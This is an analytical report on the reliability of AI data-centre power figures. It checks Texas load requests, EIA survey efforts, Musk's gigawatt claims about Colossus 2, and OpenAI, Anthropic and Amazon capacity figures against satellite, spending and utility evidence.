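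But in August 2026 MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to SpaceXAI's two Memphis campuses combined, according to a Commercial Appeal report relayed by Voltgrid News. That is barely more than the first substation's planned capacity. It is unclear from the report whether the figure is a metered peak or a contracted maximum. Either way, it is at most 39% of Colossus 1's rated facility power, and some of it went to the other campus.

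The utility's figure alone would suggest that Colossus 1 was less than half its stated size, which conflicts with the figure of more than 300 megawatts from Anthropic, the site's tenant. The 15 permitted turbines would bring the total supply to about 340 megawatts, near the bottom of the range for the site's likely draw. These turbines are all the same model, and if it is larger than the average of the original 35, the total would be higher and fit the range better.

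### Requests that never become load

Load requests are the weakest of the five records and give the largest numbers. In Texas, developers have asked to connect 474 gigawatts of data centres, up from 48 in 2023 and more than five times the state's record peak demand. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on a Reuters analysis from September 1, 2026, which found more than 700 gigawatts of requests across the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South.

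Most of the 474 gigawatts requested can't be real demand. Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*, identified at least 248 planned projects in the state. If those projects accounted for all 474 gigawatts, they would average 1.9 gigawatts each, nearly twice the current IT power of the largest operating site in Epoch AI's ranking. A developer that needs one site may request power at several. It also has good reason to apply before its plans are firm, because its place in the queue can determine when it gets connected.

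Nobody yet knows what share of the 474 gigawatts requested will become actual demand. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas Public Utility Commission, complained that the state has to plan power lines without knowing which requests are real. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, can compare past requests with the load that followed, but the result would be a poor guide to the present queue. In 2023 the queue was a tenth of its current size, and developers had less reason to reserve places they might never use.

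PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, has a similar problem. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy asked in October 2026 for a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The request suggests that PJM did not have a complete record of this.

When the utility company Exelon demanded more collateral from developers, its pipeline of data centres shrank by 40%, even though it had already classed those projects as highly probable. The drop shows that a large part of the pipeline was speculative even after screening. The other 60% may not all be built either, because a developer can post collateral and still cancel.

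*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes how other utilities and states are introducing special tariffs for large customers for the same reason. Texas now also studies requests in batches, but BloombergNEF found no evidence so far that this has helped. When such rules take effect, a queue can shrink sharply even if companies still plan to build the same amount.

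### Announcements that never become buildings

EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (October 2026) reported that about 35% of announced US capacity may be built. The estimate covers thousands of planned facilities, but the article doesn't identify who made it or explain how, so the original can't be checked. The number is plausible but too poorly sourced for forecasters to use in discounting company announcements.

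The same article mentions a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule. This is compatible with the 35%, because the two figures measure different things. A project that opens two years late would count toward the 35% but not toward the Goldman Sachs estimate. Projects due soon are also more likely to have land, permits and customers.

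The claim that half of the data centres due in 2026 faced delays is easier to trace. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes it to a February report by Sightline Climate, a data firm. Sightline found no signs of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year. In the US, it expected about 12 gigawatts in 2026 but counted only 5 under construction.

SemiAnalysis called this count far too low, because its satellite images showed more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind that argument, but the property firm JLL also found much more construction. JLL counted over 35 gigawatts across North America in early 2026, according to GlobeSt (2026). This suggests that Sightline was missing buildings, though it doesn't show how much capacity would open in 2026, because much of that construction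 was due in 2027 or later.

Estimates of the total pipeline differ just as much. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) put the known US pipeline of large data centres at about 45 gigawatts of IT capacity in July. BloombergNEF found that the announced US pipeline had grown by 101 gigawatts since December 2025, more than twice Synergy's total. A company's record of completing announced projects can be useful, but a national completion rate means little unless we know which projects it counts. For example, if 40 gigawatts were eventually built, the rate would be 89% of Synergy's pipeline but 8% of the requests in Texas.

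### Official statistics at the end of 2026

Companies' combined claims could be checked against national electricity statistics, but the US government doesn't yet have measured figures for data centres. The most quoted estimate is 176 terawatt-hours (millions of megawatt-hours) in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* takes this figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

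The laboratory uses a model instead of meter readings. The model combines equipment shipments with estimates of each device's annual electricity use and simulations of the cooling (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026). This makes it closer to Epoch AI's calculations from chip sales than to an independent check on them. The latest version projects that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, also relies on assumptions for its long-term projections. In its high-demand case, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, as Utility Dive reported.

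Average power is often confused with capacity or peak demand, which are also given in gigawatts. The 176 terawatt-hours come to an average of 20 gigawatts, and the 649 to an average of 74. S&P Global (2026) reports an estimate by its 451 Research unit that the US grid supplied about 64.4 gigawatts to data centres in 2025, including those that mine cryptocurrency. That figure is probably capacity or peak demand. As an average, it would come to 564 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times the laboratory's figure for 2023, and cryptocurrency and two years of growth are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

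The comparison of 700 gigawatts of requests with current US consumption appears to confuse the same quantities. Stanciuc says the requests are more than ten times consumption, which is consistent with the 64.4-gigawatt figure. They would be 35 times the average draw in 2023.

#### The EIA's surveys

The EIA has been trying to collect real data for years, beginning with a survey it tested on 50 data centre buildings as part of its 2018 study of commercial buildings. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that valid statistics would require a good list of data centres and cooperation from the industry. In 2024 the agency used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but it stopped after two of them sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

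The next attempt was a set of voluntary pilot studies, which EIA (2026) announced in March 2026 for Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each, including its energy sources, electricity consumption and cooling. A company with 20 sites in Texas could therefore report only on the one it most wanted to disclose. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) raised similar objections and published a reply in which the agency promised to finish the pilots by September 30 and then conduct a mandatory survey.

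Voluntary surveys of this industry have a poor record. When Texas asked data centre companies about their water use, fewer than a third responded, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026). As of late November, the EIA had apparently not published any results from its 2026 pilots.

On November 27 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of IT equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents a year. The notice does not state whether they would have to answer, despite an earlier promise that they would. Because a confidentiality law protects individual responses, the EIA would publish only aggregate figures. These could show that the industry's combined claims are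 too high, but not which company had exaggerated.

More records are coming. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires the EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities. Federal regulators have also approved a rule that requires utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM's region. Utilities already meter these loads, which would give their reports an advantage over a survey of data centre owners, but the reports would still miss power from on-site turbines.

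Comments on Form EIA-872 are due by January 26, 2027, and the agency plans to carry out the survey later that year, collecting data for 2026.

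## Whether Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt in January 2026

Colossus 2 is the larger of SpaceXAI's two data centres around Memphis. The company, then called xAI, began the project on March 7, 2025, when it bought a million-square-foot warehouse. In the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site by August 22. They estimated the chillers' cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on September 8 and estimated the same capacity.

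The title of the SemiAnalysis article called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World", but the text describes a site that had not yet reached one gigawatt. Seven 35-megawatt gas turbines were running at a former power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and xAI had about 460 megawatts of turbines installed or under construction there. The rental company Solaris expected to have over 1.1 gigawatts of turbines running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, some of them at Colossus 1. xAI still had to raise the money for most of the chips.

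On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and adding, "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." Some outlets, including Teslarati, reported this as fact. On January 19, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but "likely won't reach 1 GW of power until May". 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reproduces both posts and gives Epoch AI's estimate that the site had about 350 megawatts of cooling.

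### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch AI's reply was two sentences long. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A gigawatt at Colossus 2 means about 550,000 Blackwell GPUs running at full power.
2. That many GPUs give off far more than 350 megawatts of heat.
3. The cooling equipment on the site can remove only about 350 megawatts.
4. Cold winter air does not close the gap.
5. Therefore the site is not yet running at a gigawatt. At the rate xAI is adding cooling, it will get there around May.

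The number of GPUs comes from an earlier post by Musk, not the January one. On July 22, 2025, he wrote that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" would start going online within weeks, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI's Colossus 1 Supercluster With 230k GPUs* (2025). Epoch AI was therefore testing two of Musk's claims together. That seems fair, because the claims are consistent with each other. At the 1.91 to 2.00 kilowatts per GPU in SpaceX's prospectus, 550,000 GPUs have a server power of 1.05 to 1.10 gigawatts. But someone could reject the figure of 550,000 GPUs and still defend the one-gigawatt claim by saying that Musk meant some other quantity.

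#### Which gigawatt Musk meant

Musk did not say whether he was counting chips, servers, the whole site or the power supply. The table applies each definition of load to the hardware that SpaceX later disclosed, using Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for IT overhead and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The last column adds Colossus 1, which Epoch AI puts at 340 megawatts of IT power.

| What the figure counts | GB200 cluster | GB200 and GB300 clusters | Both clusters plus Colossus 1 |
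|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 210 MW | 430 MW | 728 MW |
| IT power | 239 MW | 490 MW | 830 MW |
| Facility power | 287–335 MW | 588–686 MW | 996–1,162 MW |

The GB200 cluster, the first that xAI brought online at the site, is a long way from a gigawatt on every row. Even with cooling and electrical losses included, and with the less favourable PUE, it reaches a third of one. (The GPUs alone, at 1.2 kilowatts each, come to 132 megawatts.)

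It is less clear whether the GB300 cluster was also running by January 17. SpaceX says the GB200s took 91 days to bring online and the GB300s took 64, but gives no dates. Epoch AI thinks the GB200s were online by October 19, 2025 and lists the GB300s only from April 6, 2026. But if the 64 days began on October 19, they ended on December 22, almost four weeks before Musk's post. Epoch AI's figure for January would then be too low by half, but the site would still have had no more than 686 megawatts of facility power.

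Only the bottom right corner of the table reaches a gigawatt. That figure requires assuming that the GB300s were already running and that Musk was counting cooling, losses and a second data centre elsewhere in Memphis, although his post named only Colossus 2.

#### Cooling that the satellite missed

xAI could have had chillers on trailers that Epoch AI's satellite image missed. The image was recent, though. It dates from January 13, four days before the post, and shows a nearly complete array of dry coolers (large fans that cool water in a closed loop) and two more arrays apparently under construction.

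The main problem with this objection is the amount of cooling Epoch AI would have had to miss. A gigawatt of facility power would mean 714 to 833 megawatts of IT power, so the site would have needed at least 364 megawatts of cooling beyond what Epoch AI found. If 121 chillers remove 200 megawatts, that would take another 220 chillers of the same size. Trailers might have added tens of megawatts without anyone noticing, but hardly 364.

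Epoch AI could also have misjudged the equipment it did see. Its usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would raise 350 megawatts to 490. Even a factor of two, the largest error Epoch AI considers possible, would raise it only to 700 megawatts, slightly less than a gigawatt site needs at the higher PUE.

#### Winter air

The least explained part of Epoch AI's argument is its statement that the site fell short "even in winter conditions." Based on the prospectus figures, 550,000 GPUs need about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, which is 3.4 times the site's cooling capacity. At the 78% of rated power that Latif and colleagues measured during training, the heat would still be 2.7 times what the cooling could remove.

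That is more plausible than it sounds for dry coolers, which remove heat roughly in proportion to the difference in temperature between the water and the air. If a unit is sized for water at 45°C and air at 35°C, the difference is 10°C. When the air is at 15°C, the difference is 30°C, so in principle the unit could remove three times as much heat. Pumps and pipes would limit the gain, and Epoch AI may have allowed for all this in its calculation. But in January the dry coolers were not quite finished, and the working equipment was mostly chillers, which gain less from cold weather because their compressors limit their capacity.

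The number of GPUs removes the little doubt that the cooling evidence left. With 110,000 GPUs, or 220,000 at most, the site could not have drawn a gigawatt even with unlimited cooling.

#### Power supply rather than load

Even the power available to the site, which Musk might have meant rather than what the computers could draw, appears to have been below one gigawatt. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that Southaven had 27 turbines with a combined 495 megawatts in late 2025, and that the next 19, with about 500 megawatts, arrived between March and May 2026. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no power from the utility. Even if Colossus 2 had received all of the roughly 160 megawatts that MLGW later supplied to the two Memphis campuses, the total would have been about 655 megawatts.

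Batteries could have raised the site's output for a few hours, but they have to recharge from the same turbines. In January 2026 a gigawatt of supply existed only in rental contracts and an application for a permanent gas plant. Mississippi's environmental regulator approved the application in March.

This reading comes closer to Musk's number than the GB200 cluster's load does, and it shows how an executive could reach an inflated figure without inventing anything. But even on this reading, the working equipment amounts to only about half a gigawatt.

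### What SpaceX told investors

In the version of its prospectus filed on June 1, 2026, SpaceX described xAI as "the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The wording is similar to Musk's post, but the glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" loosely, to cover any infrastructure "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more".

A half-finished site meets that definition if its design is large enough, and so does a power plant or a power line. The glossary also describes the data centres of Colossus 2 as "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", so the cluster may include other buildings. The sentence in the prospectus may well be true, and it would have been just as true in January, but it does not support the claim that Colossus 2 was running at a gigawatt then.

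SpaceX stated in its prospectus that "COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". That June figure for both sites is about the same as the one Musk had given in January for Colossus 2 alone.

#### Adding up the 1.0 gigawatt

The parts that SpaceX lists do not quite add up to its total. If "compute power" means server power, Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 megawatts (Epoch AI's 340 megawatts of IT power divided by 1.14). The GB200 cluster adds 210 megawatts and the GB300 cluster 220. These add up to 730 megawatts. SpaceX expected the next phase at Colossus 2 to add over 400 megawatts "once fully operational", which would bring the sum to at least 1,130.

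The stated total lies between those two sums. This could be because about two thirds of the next phase was already in place on June 1 and SpaceX included it, but the company's later statements make that less likely. On an earnings call in August, the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, gave past figures for SpaceX's "nameplate compute", which Bavto (2026) tabulated for the data centre directory Baxtel. They show 1.0 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 in the second. If the first-quarter figure had included two thirds of the next phase, only about 130 megawatts of the planned 400 would have remained for the second quarter, when the total grew by 400. SpaceX did say "over" 400, so the phase could have been much larger than planned.

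It seems more likely that SpaceX counts somewhat more power per site than Epoch AI does. Johnsen gave 400 megawatts for the second quarter of 2025, when Colossus 2 had no GPUs running, so nearly all of this was presumably Colossus 1. Using 400 megawatts for Colossus 1 instead of 300 brings the sum of the parts to 830 megawatts, as does treating all the company's figures as IT power. The remaining 170 megawatts needed to reach one gigawatt could come from rounding, smaller sites, or GPUs that SpaceX had installed but not yet switched on.

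| Date | Nameplate compute, SpaceX | IT power of both Colossus sites, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 GW | 0.34 GW |
| End of March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW (April 6) |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.29 GW (June 15) |
| End of September 2026 | 1.7 GW | between 1.29 and 1.59 GW |
| End of 2026 | over 2 GW (company forecast) | – |

SpaceX's figures are 9% to 20% above Epoch AI's in the first three rows, where a direct comparison is possible. That is good agreement, given that their figures differed by a factor of three or four in January. The June figure also appears in Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026), and the September figure comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

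Bavto points out that nobody on the call defined "nameplate compute". It is probably the same as the "Nameplate Compute Draw" in the prospectus, which leaves out cooling. Other gigawatt figures from the call are also easy to confuse. Musk expected computing capacity to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 by the end of 2027. He separately gave a tentative target of 20 gigawatts for power and cooling, though he thought about 15, measured at the power plant, was realistic.

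Johnsen's history is probably the best evidence on the January dispute because it doesn't rely on satellite images or conversion constants. At the end of March, ten weeks after Musk's post, SpaceX had 1.0 gigawatt in total. Colossus 1 accounted for 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts of that, so Colossus 2 had at most 0.6 to 0.7 gigawatts by the company's own count.

### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI has since revised its record of Colossus 2, which now lists 239 megawatts of IT power in January. That is well below the 350 megawatts of cooling Epoch had found, because Epoch bases the new figure on the GB200 cluster in the prospectus.

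| Date | IT power | Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 287–335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 588–686 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW |
| November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,495–1,744 MW |

Colossus 2's facility power passed one gigawatt between April 6 and June 15. Epoch AI's estimate of May falls in the middle of that period, and Musk's claim was between 11 weeks and five months early. The site's IT power passed one gigawatt only after June 15, which makes Musk's claim at least five months early and Epoch AI's estimate at least two weeks early. Epoch AI wrote only "1 GW of power" in its post, but its database was using facility power in late 2025, so facility power is probably the fairer measure for its forecast.

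Musk's April date for 1.5 gigawatts was off by more. Colossus 2 had about that much facility power in November, seven months later, and has not reached it in IT power.

Epoch AI comes out ahead in this comparison, but it also keeps the record the comparison relies on. The June entry in that record is partly a company projection, although Epoch AI checked it against the cooling equipment and turbines. SpaceX's nameplate figures provide a partly independent check. Subtracting 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts for Colossus 1 leaves 1.0 to 1.1 gigawatts for Colossus 2 at the end of June, up from 0.6 to 0.7 at the end of March. If smaller sites contributed little to the totals, Colossus 2 also crossed one gigawatt in the second quarter by SpaceX's own measure.

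Epoch AI also made a mistake about this site. In November 2025, it forecast that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, which was between one and four and a half months too early. The forecast was only weeks later than the date Musk went on to claim, so anyone who relied on it would have found his post quite believable. Epoch AI corrected itself in January, when a new image showed how little cooling had been installed.

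Some of that optimism comes from the method. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* explains that each milestone is dated to the earliest point by which Epoch AI expects the site to have reached it. If the errors all make the dates too early, a forecaster should treat the dates as a lower limit rather than a best guess.

Musk's claim was wrong about the date by months, but Colossus 2 was growing about as fast as any site ever built. Epoch AI saw land clearing begin on February 28, 2025, so the site took 13 to 16 months to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI expected the other large sites it was tracking in November 2025 to take up to 3.6 years. Turbines also arrived far ahead of schedule. SemiAnalysis had reported that Solaris was aiming for over 1.1 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2027, but Cleanview counted about 1.3 gigawatts at Southaven alone in May 2026.

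### The claim of December 6, 2026

On December 6, 2026, Musk made a larger claim about the same site. He posted that the IT power capacity of Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days, according to *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, an article on the Chinese business news site TMTPost. The article gives the current capacity as 1,246 megawatts, the same as Epoch AI's figure for November. Doubling it would mean about 2.5 gigawatts by January 5, 2027.

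This claim is easier to test than the January claim because it specifies IT power, has a fairly well-established starting point, and includes a deadline.

#### Chips

Another 1,246 megawatts of IT power would be enough for about 546,000 GB300 GPUs at 2.28 kilowatts each, or about 358,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which need an estimated 3.48 kilowatts each. Musk said in August that SpaceX would build only on the Rubin generation from then on, so the real number could be anywhere between the two.

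Installing 546,000 GPUs in 30 days would mean about 18,000 a day, and SpaceX has never come close to that rate. The GB300 cluster took 64 days for 110,000 GPUs, or about 1,700 a day. Nameplate compute rose by 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter and 0.3 in the third, which at 2.0 kilowatts per GPU is about 200,000 and 150,000 GPUs. SpaceX would have to add more than three and a half times its third-quarter total in a third of the time.

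The doubling is also hard to reconcile with SpaceX's spending. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion in IT hardware per gigawatt of server power, the new machines would cost about $33 billion. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter, and Bavto reports that the company told investors to expect total capital spending of about $18 billion in each of the next two quarters. The new machines would use up almost all of the spending planned for those two quarters. However, a company can lease GPUs or pay for them after delivery, so a low spending figure does not rule out a large shipment.

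Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. His statement is consistent with a large delivery either around the turn of the year or in June.

#### Projections

The August version of Epoch AI's timeline has Colossus 2 reaching 1,531 megawatts of IT power on February 25, 2027, when Epoch AI expects the third building to be complete. Epoch AI expects the site's permanent cooling to support about 1,390 megawatts by then and thinks mobile coolers might have to make up the rest. Musk's figure is 63% higher than Epoch AI's 1,531 megawatts and is for a date seven weeks earlier.

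The site was roughly on that schedule in the autumn. Steady growth from June to February would give about 1,265 megawatts in early November, and Epoch AI's figure for that month is 1,246. But the projection is four months old, and SpaceX has started more buildings since.

The best case for Musk's claim comes from SemiAnalysis. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX needs about five months to build an extension in Memphis called "MiniHard", and about four to build another on a former gun range just across the border in Mississippi. SemiAnalysis told its clients on June 23 that MiniHard was already under construction. Five months from then is late November, so a large block of capacity could be ready in December. Past monthly averages are also a poor guide to any one month when capacity is added a whole building at a time.

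Still, Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Colossus 2 as adding nearly two gigawatts in just under a year. Musk's claim would mean that well over half of that was added in a single month. SemiAnalysis is about as optimistic about SpaceX's building speed as any outside analyst, but even its published account does not clearly support Musk's 30-day figure.

#### Power

At 2,492 megawatts of IT power, Colossus 2 would have a facility power of 3.0 to 3.5 gigawatts. If its servers drew 78% of their rated power and the cooling load fell in proportion, the site would use 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts while training. The table lists the sources that could supply that power.

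| Source | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines at Southaven | about 1.3 GW in May 2026 | SpaceX has agreed to remove them all by July 2027 |
| 41 permanent turbines at Southaven | about 1.2 GW | Permitted in March 2026; none installed by mid-May |
| Grid link to TVA | "almost a gigawatt", according to Musk | No date; TVA's reported approval is for more than 100 MW |
| Five large Doosan gas turbines | 1.9 GW | On order |
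| Batteries | 5.9 GWh | Being installed; they store power but do not generate it |

The temporary turbines have little spare capacity. With its present 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the site probably draws 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total, about what those turbines could produce in May. The number of turbines later grew from 59 to 69, which would provide about 1.5 gigawatts if their average size stayed the same. Doubling the site would therefore require a second supply of about the same size.

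The permanent plant could provide most of it. Voltgrid News reports that Mississippi has upheld the permit for the 41 turbines after a challenge. But SpaceX is supposed to replace the temporary turbines with the permanent ones, so the combined 2.7 gigawatts would be available only while both sets were running. The permit also isn't evidence that SpaceX has installed the turbines, only that it is allowed to run them. At Colossus 1, xAI once had more than twice as many turbines on the site as its later permit covered, so the company may have more or fewer turbines than its permits list.

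The link to TVA is the newest source of power and the least certain. Musk posted on November 29 that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts and that the link "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". He gave no date, and Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA or MLGW confirming the connection. In August a TVA official had said that SpaceXAI would build the lines and transformers itself, so the timing depends largely on the company. A full gigawatt from the grid would support 714 to 833 megawatts of IT power, or 57% to 67% of the increase Musk announced.

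SemiAnalysis says the batteries would be the largest such installation in the world. But 5.9 gigawatt-hours could run the additional computers for less than five hours. That is enough to cover peaks, which lets SpaceX size its turbines closer to the average load, but not enough to replace a missing power plant for a month.

If SpaceX kept the temporary turbines, had most of the permanent ones running and switched on the grid link by early January, it would have about 3.7 gigawatts, enough for a doubled site. All three steps are possible, but there is no public evidence yet that the new turbines or the grid link are delivering power.

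#### What would count as doubling

Whether the claim is plausible depends on what Musk means by "capacity". On the August call, he said he wanted "far more power cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs", because GPUs are the expensive part. A company that builds this way will often have finished halls waiting for chips. The schedule for MiniHard makes the claim at least plausible if he means that SpaceX will finish buildings with power and cooling for another 1.2 gigawatts of computers. To have those computers running, SpaceX would need a delivery of computers several times larger than any it has reported.

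SpaceX's own forecast fits the weaker meaning better. The company told investors to expect over 2 gigawatts of nameplate compute by the end of 2026. Colossus 1 and a doubled Colossus 2 would together have 2.5 to 2.8 gigawatts, depending on whether nameplate means server power or IT power. "Over 2" could include that range, but if SpaceX had expected 2.8 gigawatts in December, it would probably have said so in August, unless the plan changed in the autumn.

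Musk's past claims about these sites don't give a simple factor for correcting new ones. His January 2026 figure for Colossus 2 was months early, but his September 2024 announcement of 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 was physically possible even though most of the visible evidence at the time was against it. SpaceX's nameplate figure for December 31 counts installed GPUs, so it will be the first good test of whether they have arrived. Checking whether the buildings are ready for them will require a sharp satellite image of the cooling equipment at Memphis and Southaven from the first week of January.

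## How other companies' figures compare with outside estimates

Musk's January 2026 figure for Colossus 2 was about three times the power the site could use at the time. Other AI companies' testable figures for capacity they already had were much closer to outside estimates. Many of their figures can't be tested, usually because the company didn't explain what it was counting.

### OpenAI's year-end gigawatts

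The day after Musk's post, OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and "~1.9 GW in 2025" (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). She was arguing that revenue follows compute, and revenue had grown about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. She did not explain whether the gigawatts were IT power or facility power. OpenAI's own chart, which Epoch AI reproduces, shows that they are year-end values and labels the last one "2025E", so that figure was still an estimate.

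Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the hourly price of renting an H100-equivalent.

| End of year | H100-equivalents implied by OpenAI's gigawatts | H100-equivalents implied by its spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
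| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two methods differ by only 6% for 2025. For 2024, spending implies about a third more computing capacity than OpenAI's figure of 0.6 gigawatts, equivalent to roughly 0.8 gigawatts. The 90% intervals overlap, so the gap may be noise. If it is real, OpenAI understated its 2024 capacity and therefore overstated its growth. Its power capacity would have risen about 2.3-fold in 2025, from 0.8 to 1.8 gigawatts, rather than threefold. For forecasts that extrapolate the trend, this difference in growth would matter more than the 6% difference in 2025 capacity.

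OpenAI's estimated total also depends on whether Friar meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to IT power, partly because facility power would leave OpenAI with a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100-equivalents. But the total is that low only if the PUE is about 1.7, the top of the range that Epoch AI allows. At a more normal PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, OpenAI would have had 1.2 to 1.5 million, which is still within the interval estimated from its spending. IT power is the better guess because the industry quotes it more often, but the cloud bills don't rule out facility power.

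Satellite evidence provides a lower bound on OpenAI's computing power. At the end of 2025, the four sites where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user had a combined 980,000 H100-equivalents, 56% of the total implied by Friar's figure. Microsoft shares two of those sites, so OpenAI used only part of that capacity.

OpenAI has disclosed less since then. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) set out the company's compute strategy in August but gave no new total in gigawatts.

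### Anthropic's capacity, as estimated by a rival

The usual figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to investors that Bloomberg obtained. According to Futurism, the memo also contrasted OpenAI's plan for 30 gigawatts by 2030 with seven or eight for Anthropic by the end of 2027. Those dates are three years apart, so the comparison is little help in judging which company is growing faster, and it suggests that OpenAI wanted Anthropic to look small.

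If so, the 1.4 gigawatts would probably be too low, but Anthropic's spending suggests it is too high. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, and 42% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is about 0.8 gigawatts.

Estimates of capacity at Amazon's data centers support the memo. Amazon has two large campuses that mainly or entirely serve Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. Both use Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had 470,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It assumes that Trainium2 provides 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives the two campuses a combined 0.9 gigawatts of IT power. Anthropic was also renting Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs elsewhere, so a total of 0.8 gigawatts is hard to believe unless Anthropic was using much less of the Mississippi site than analysts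 think.

Epoch AI suggests several reasons why an estimate based on spending could be too low. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so that capacity would have added little to the year's spending. It also probably pays less per chip for Trainium and TPUs than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's GPUs, and the two companies may account for their costs differently. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, and public evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

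### Trainium chips in Indiana and Mississippi

Amazon's chip counts show how a correct figure can become wrong when someone else attributes it to a particular location. On October 29, 2025, Amazon announced that Project Rainier, the computing cluster it had built for Anthropic, had "nearly half a million Trainium2 chips". It described the project as "spread across multiple data centers in the United States" and expected Anthropic's model, Claude, to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year.

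The same day, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the chips were all on one seven-building campus, which would have over a million by the end of the year. Amazon had promised a million chips for Claude, counting chips at any location.

To compare these counts with outside estimates, we can convert H100-equivalents to Trainium2s, each of which counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's October estimate for New Carlisle was 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 460,000 Trainium2s. That matches Amazon's "nearly half a million" if Amazon was counting only New Carlisle. If it was also counting Mississippi, Epoch AI's total would be about 780,000, and Amazon's figure would be more than a third below that.

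Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 700,000 chips by the end of December, so SiliconANGLE's figure for that site was too high by a factor of 1.4. The two campuses together had about 1.04 million, which fits Amazon's forecast for the company as a whole. New Carlisle didn't reach a million chips on its own until about March 2026.

Amazon's page may have added to the confusion. The summary at the top describes Claude as "now on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips", but in the text below, Amazon still expects Claude to reach that number by the end of the year. Amazon probably updated only one of them. Anyone who quotes the summary with the article's date will date the millionth chip about two months too early.

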